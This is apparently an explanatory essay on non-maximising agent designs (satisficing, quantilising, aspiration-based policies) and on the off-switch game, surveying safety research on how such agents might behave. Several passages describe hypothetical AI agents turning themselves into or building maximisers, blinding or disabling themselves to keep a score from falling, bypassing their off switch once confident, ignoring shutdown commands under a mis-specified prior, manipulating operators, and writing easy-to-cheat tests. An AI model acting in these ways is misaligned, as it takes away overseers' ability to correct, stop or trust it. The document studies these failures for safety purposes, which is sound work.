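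Suppose the factory agent has the count objective and accepts any plan with an expected count of at least 1,000. If it is 99% sure that the warehouse holds 1,020 clips, its expected count is about 1,010, so it can stop. A recount might raise that figure slightly, but the agent doesn't need a higher one.

Other plans pass the test too. Seizing a steelworks for a 98% chance of a billion clips has an expected count of 980 million. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion clips has an expected count of a million, although it will almost certainly leave the order unfilled. The agent therefore needs another way to choose between acceptable plans, and in Simon's version the choice depends on the order of the search. An agent that looks at ordinary production schedules first will find one that works and never consider the steelworks.

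A threshold is easier to defend when it covers only one part of a task. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes SafeThink, a method that requires a reasoning model's output to reach a minimum safety score but doesn't try to raise the score further. To check that the minimum was enough, the researchers generated 20 responses to each prompt and scored them with a separate safety model. The proportion of safe responses rose sharply as scores approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. Raising scores further would have added little safety and could have made the answers too cautious to be useful.

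Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency that the power-seeking theorem describes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends that analysis to rules other than maximising. In the earlier example with Off and two rooms, a maximiser stayed on in four of the six orders of the rewards 5, 2 and 1. Take a satisficer that picks at random among the states worth at least 2. It always stays on in the two orders where Off is worth 1, and half the time in the other four, which also averages two-thirds. (Thorstad's doubts about what such counts can predict apply here as well.)

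### Whether a satisficer would build a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that satisficing may not last. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score, so putting one in charge gives an expected score at least as high as putting a satisficer in charge, unless others punish agents for being maximisers. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code may find it easier to turn itself into a maximiser than to work out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless something very reliably stops them from becoming maximisers.

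One objection is that a satisficer with an adequate plan has no need to become a maximiser. Becoming one would also be acceptable, but the agent has no preference between acceptable plans.

One reader of the essay replied with a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer rewrites itself as one before the toss.

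The agent needs to rewrite itself only because it decides one step at a time. If it could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it, as Meacham's rule requires of Eve, it would plan to refuse the 9 clips. It would still behave like a maximiser, because no other strategy reaches 9 on average. With a target of 8.5, it could have met the target without rewriting itself. So the pressure to maximise comes from setting a target close to the best achievable score, and the owner can reduce that pressure by lowering the target.

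An agent with a modest target can still cause accidents. Even if it can't edit its own code, it could build a separate machine that makes as many clips as possible, and that machine might keep running long after the agent had met its target. Armstrong admits that a ban on building "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to code. Requiring that the agent's expected count never fall below the threshold again doesn't help either. Armstrong points out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it never learns anything new.

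Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a satisficer might create a maximiser, but not that it would generally prefer to. The risk depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds first, and the threshold does not control that.

### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does control it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the rule, which Taylor called quantilising. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10% or 1%, measured by base probability.

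Suppose the base for the factory agent is the behaviour of human factory managers, one in a million of whom would seize a steelworks:

| Plan | Expected clips | Human managers | Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | Quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machines slowly | 700 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Run them normally | 1,000 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Add an evening shift | 1,300 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Rebuild the slowest machine | 1,500 | 0.9999% | 9.999% | 99.99% |
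| Seize a steelworks | 980 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A maximiser would seize the steelworks every time. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so one time in 10,000 and nearly always makes more clips than an ordinary manager.

The guarantee follows from the way the rule works. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

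expected harm = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(a) c(a)

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the human managers would cause. The inequality holds for every possible c, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful or write a formula for harm.

Quantilising also achieves the highest expected utility of any rule that offers this guarantee. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, and all the harm came from that action, the expected harm would exceed the limit. A rule that offers the guarantee for every kind of harm must therefore give no action more than 1/q times its base probability. A quantiliser maximises expected utility under this constraint by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as they are allowed.

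The KL penalty offers no such guarantee, because it limits how much a policy changes on average, not how much more likely any one action can become. Best-of-n sampling is closer to quantilising. If a system draws 100 plans from the base and keeps the best, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests doing this with a generative model, using a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score eventually fell under best-of-n sampling too. The guarantee limits how much worse than the base the result can be, but doesn't ensure that stronger selection helps.

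The limit on the probability of disaster also becomes weaker as the search becomes stronger. A single sample from the base is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. If only one plan in a billion would solve the problem, q has to be around a billionth to find it reliably. At that level, the limit for a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Quantilising works best when good plans are rare but disasters are much rarer.

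Quantilising partly answers Armstrong's worry. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If a human manager would build one only once in a billion times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10 million times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the base distribution. Building a maximiser would be very rare in a base distribution drawn from factory managers, but might be quite common in one drawn from AI engineers.

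### Where the guarantee runs out

Someone has to supply the quantiliser's base distribution, and human behaviour is less suitable than it sounds. A very good model of one manager might assign 99.99% probability to "run the machines normally". Even if the other 0.01% consists of better plans, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will run the machines normally 99% of the time.

Ordinary actions may also have large hidden effects, some good and some bad. Suppose half of the managers' usual plans bring an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured loss of 1,000, so that on average they do no harm. If the harmful half make more clips, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only those and loses 1,000 every time. Counted without the benefits, the average loss has doubled from 500 to 1,000, which the inequality allows, but there are no longer any benefits to offset it.

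In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that quantilising has the best worst-case guarantee if the proxy can overestimate an action's true value without limit but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can underestimate it without limit, either copying the demonstrations or fully optimising the proxy has a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed proxy. A car had to reach a finish line but earned its proxy score for moving right. A hopping robot had to travel forwards but earned its proxy score for leaning forwards. In video pinball, players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In every task, reinforcement learning on the proxy exploited the flaw,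 and the quantilisers outperformed it.

Quantilisers did less well against plain imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The theory assumes exact access to the base distribution, whereas these systems learned from a few hundred to a few thousand examples. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a contributor says that how to train a quantiliser is still an open problem.

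Long sequences of choices are a deeper problem. An agent that quantilises two separate decisions with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the base. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the expected total is still at most 100 times that of the base. But some harms come only from combinations. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, where the base gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base, but together the trades could encode a dangerous program that random trading would almost never produce.

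The agent could quantilise once, over complete plans, which restores the original limit. But if the selection of a plan from the top 1% is spread evenly over 100 independent decisions, it is about as selective as choosing from the top 95.5% each time, so each decision looks almost ordinary. The number of complete plans also grows exponentially with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that avoids listing them all and runs in polynomial time for environments with finitely many states and actions. It concludes that quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

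### Aiming for a range

A third approach gives the agent a result to achieve on average, with no instruction to exceed it. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call such a goal an aspiration in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. An aspiration can cover several measurements at once.

Suppose the factory agent has two days to make 1,000 clips on average. Each day it can run the machines slowly for 200 clips, normally for 500 or fast for 900.

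1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect, which are 400 and 1,800. Any average between them is possible, so 1,000 is feasible.
2. It does the same for each action. Starting slowly allows totals from 400 to 1,100, starting normally allows 700 to 1,400, and starting fast allows 1,100 to 1,800.
3. It freely picks a candidate action and gives it an aspiration within that action's range, as close as possible to 1,000. If it picks the slow start, it can keep the aspiration at exactly 1,000.
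4. It carries out the action and updates the aspiration. After a slow first day, it has to make 800 clips on the second.
5. No action on the second day makes exactly 800. If its free choice is to run fast, which makes 900, it also picks an action that falls short, such as running normally for 500. It then chooses at random, with a 75% chance of fast and 25% of normal, for an average of 800.

The agent ends up with either 1,100 clips or 700, averaging 1,000. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent keeps its aspiration at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals still possible. Dima and colleagues prove that this meets the original aspiration if the agent's model of its environment is correct. An aspiration can also be a range, such as 950 to 1,050, which gives the agent more freedom.

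A satisficer would accept any expected total of at least 1,000, including the highest one available. The aspiration-based agent also has an upper limit, so releasing a clip maximiser would not be an acceptable plan on its own. Even if its owner asks for "at least 1,000", the method can narrow the range during the task, and the upper limit may fall below the highest total available. The agent with the target objective kept reducing the variance of its stock and had a reason to lock the doors, but an aspiration alone gives no reward for further precision once the average is right.

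Meeting an aspiration on average does not guarantee sensible behaviour. An agent told to restore the world's average temperature could do so by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Safety has to come from how the agent uses its freedom to choose candidate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low, stay close to a trusted default policy, or avoid situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, and they regard some random choice as useful in itself, because a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

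Simple versions of these safety rules can backfire. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule that keeps its remaining aspiration away from the extremes makes it pick six apples on each of the first two days. A similar rule against large daily harvests makes it do nothing for four days and then rush. Under both rules, the agent looks only one step ahead. Other rules make it look further ahead, but they require it to predict its own later choices.

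### The price in performance

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss satisficers and quantilisers in a single paragraph and reject them. They argue that optimising less strongly would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and so "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation". They give no measurements to support this and acknowledge that most methods of this kind remain untested in frontier systems.

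Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then the code that has to pass them. If training rewards the two steps together, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Developers can instead train each step separately and have an overseer judge whether the tests look useful. This also lowers performance somewhat, but researchers have shown that it prevents this kind of cheating in language model agents.

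Proponents of non-maximising designs had already answered the charge of weakness. They argue that when an objective is only a proxy, the policy with the highest proxy score is rarely the best one for people, so maximising that score can lose real value. Carey's experiments support this on a small scale, since full optimisation gave the worst results in all three tasks. MIRI also describes a "targeted" version of quantilising that limits an agent's impact only in a chosen domain, which would at least avoid restricting everything it does.

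Shah and colleagues want to preserve performance, but Maier and colleagues see a danger in it because they expect strong optimisation to favour ways around human control.

How much is lost by stopping short of maximising probably depends on how good the objective is. For a program that a computer can check thoroughly, choosing at random from the top 1% of attempts sometimes means giving up a better answer for little gain in safety. For a five-year business plan scored by a rough proxy, the top-scoring plan may be the one to avoid. Such rules are hard to adopt in practice because they lower scores immediately, while nobody sees the disasters they prevent.

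### Maximising an objective the agent is unsure of

The rules above restrain an agent no matter how confident it is. In another proposal, the agent still maximises but is unsure what it should maximise. An agent with Eckersley's uncertain objectives also leaves some decisions to humans, but here the agent defers because doing so has higher expected utility.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan. It can act on the plan at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

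Suppose the factory agent wants to run the machines overnight. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

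Soares's correction made an agent indifferent to its off button, whereas the agent described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a reason to keep the button working. They prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the agent than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The button is valuable because the human's choice to press it or not gives the agent information about the plan. If the human pressed it at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

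As the agent becomes more confident, it has less to learn from the owner:

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.80 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8.51 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 9.40 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

With an owwho never makes the wrong choice, waiting is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 3.2 to less than 0.01, and even a small loss from delay would cancel it. If the owner makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, the agent bypasses the switch once it is more than about 94% sure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result for a human with limited rationality: the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

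An agent is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. They also warn against making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is less sure than its evidence justifies makes worse decisions, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

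In the model, the agent can also learn about the owner's preferences only from the owner's decision. An agent with another way to learn them might disable the switch, study the owner, and then decide for itself.

An agent's fading deference does little harm if its confidence is justified, but it is dangerous if the agent is wrong. Suppose the owner cares about the neighbours' sleep, but the designers gave the agent only hypotheses about clips and electricity bills. The agent can become certain that running overnight is good, and it will then interpret the owner's attempt to switch it off as a mistake. The off-switch game is based on a general framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a single sign error in the agent's model of human rewards, or a wrong prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence), can make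 it ignore a shutdown command. The paper argues that theorems about deference are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

A wrong prior can also lead an agent to manipulate the person it is supposed to obey. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), manipulating an operator changes the operator's request in one of two ways, and the agent has to guess which. An agent that leaves the operator alone and does as it is asked gets 2/3 in either case. An agent that considers one change more likely will manipulate the operator and correct for that change, because it expects to get more than 2/3. If it has guessed wrong, it gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down.
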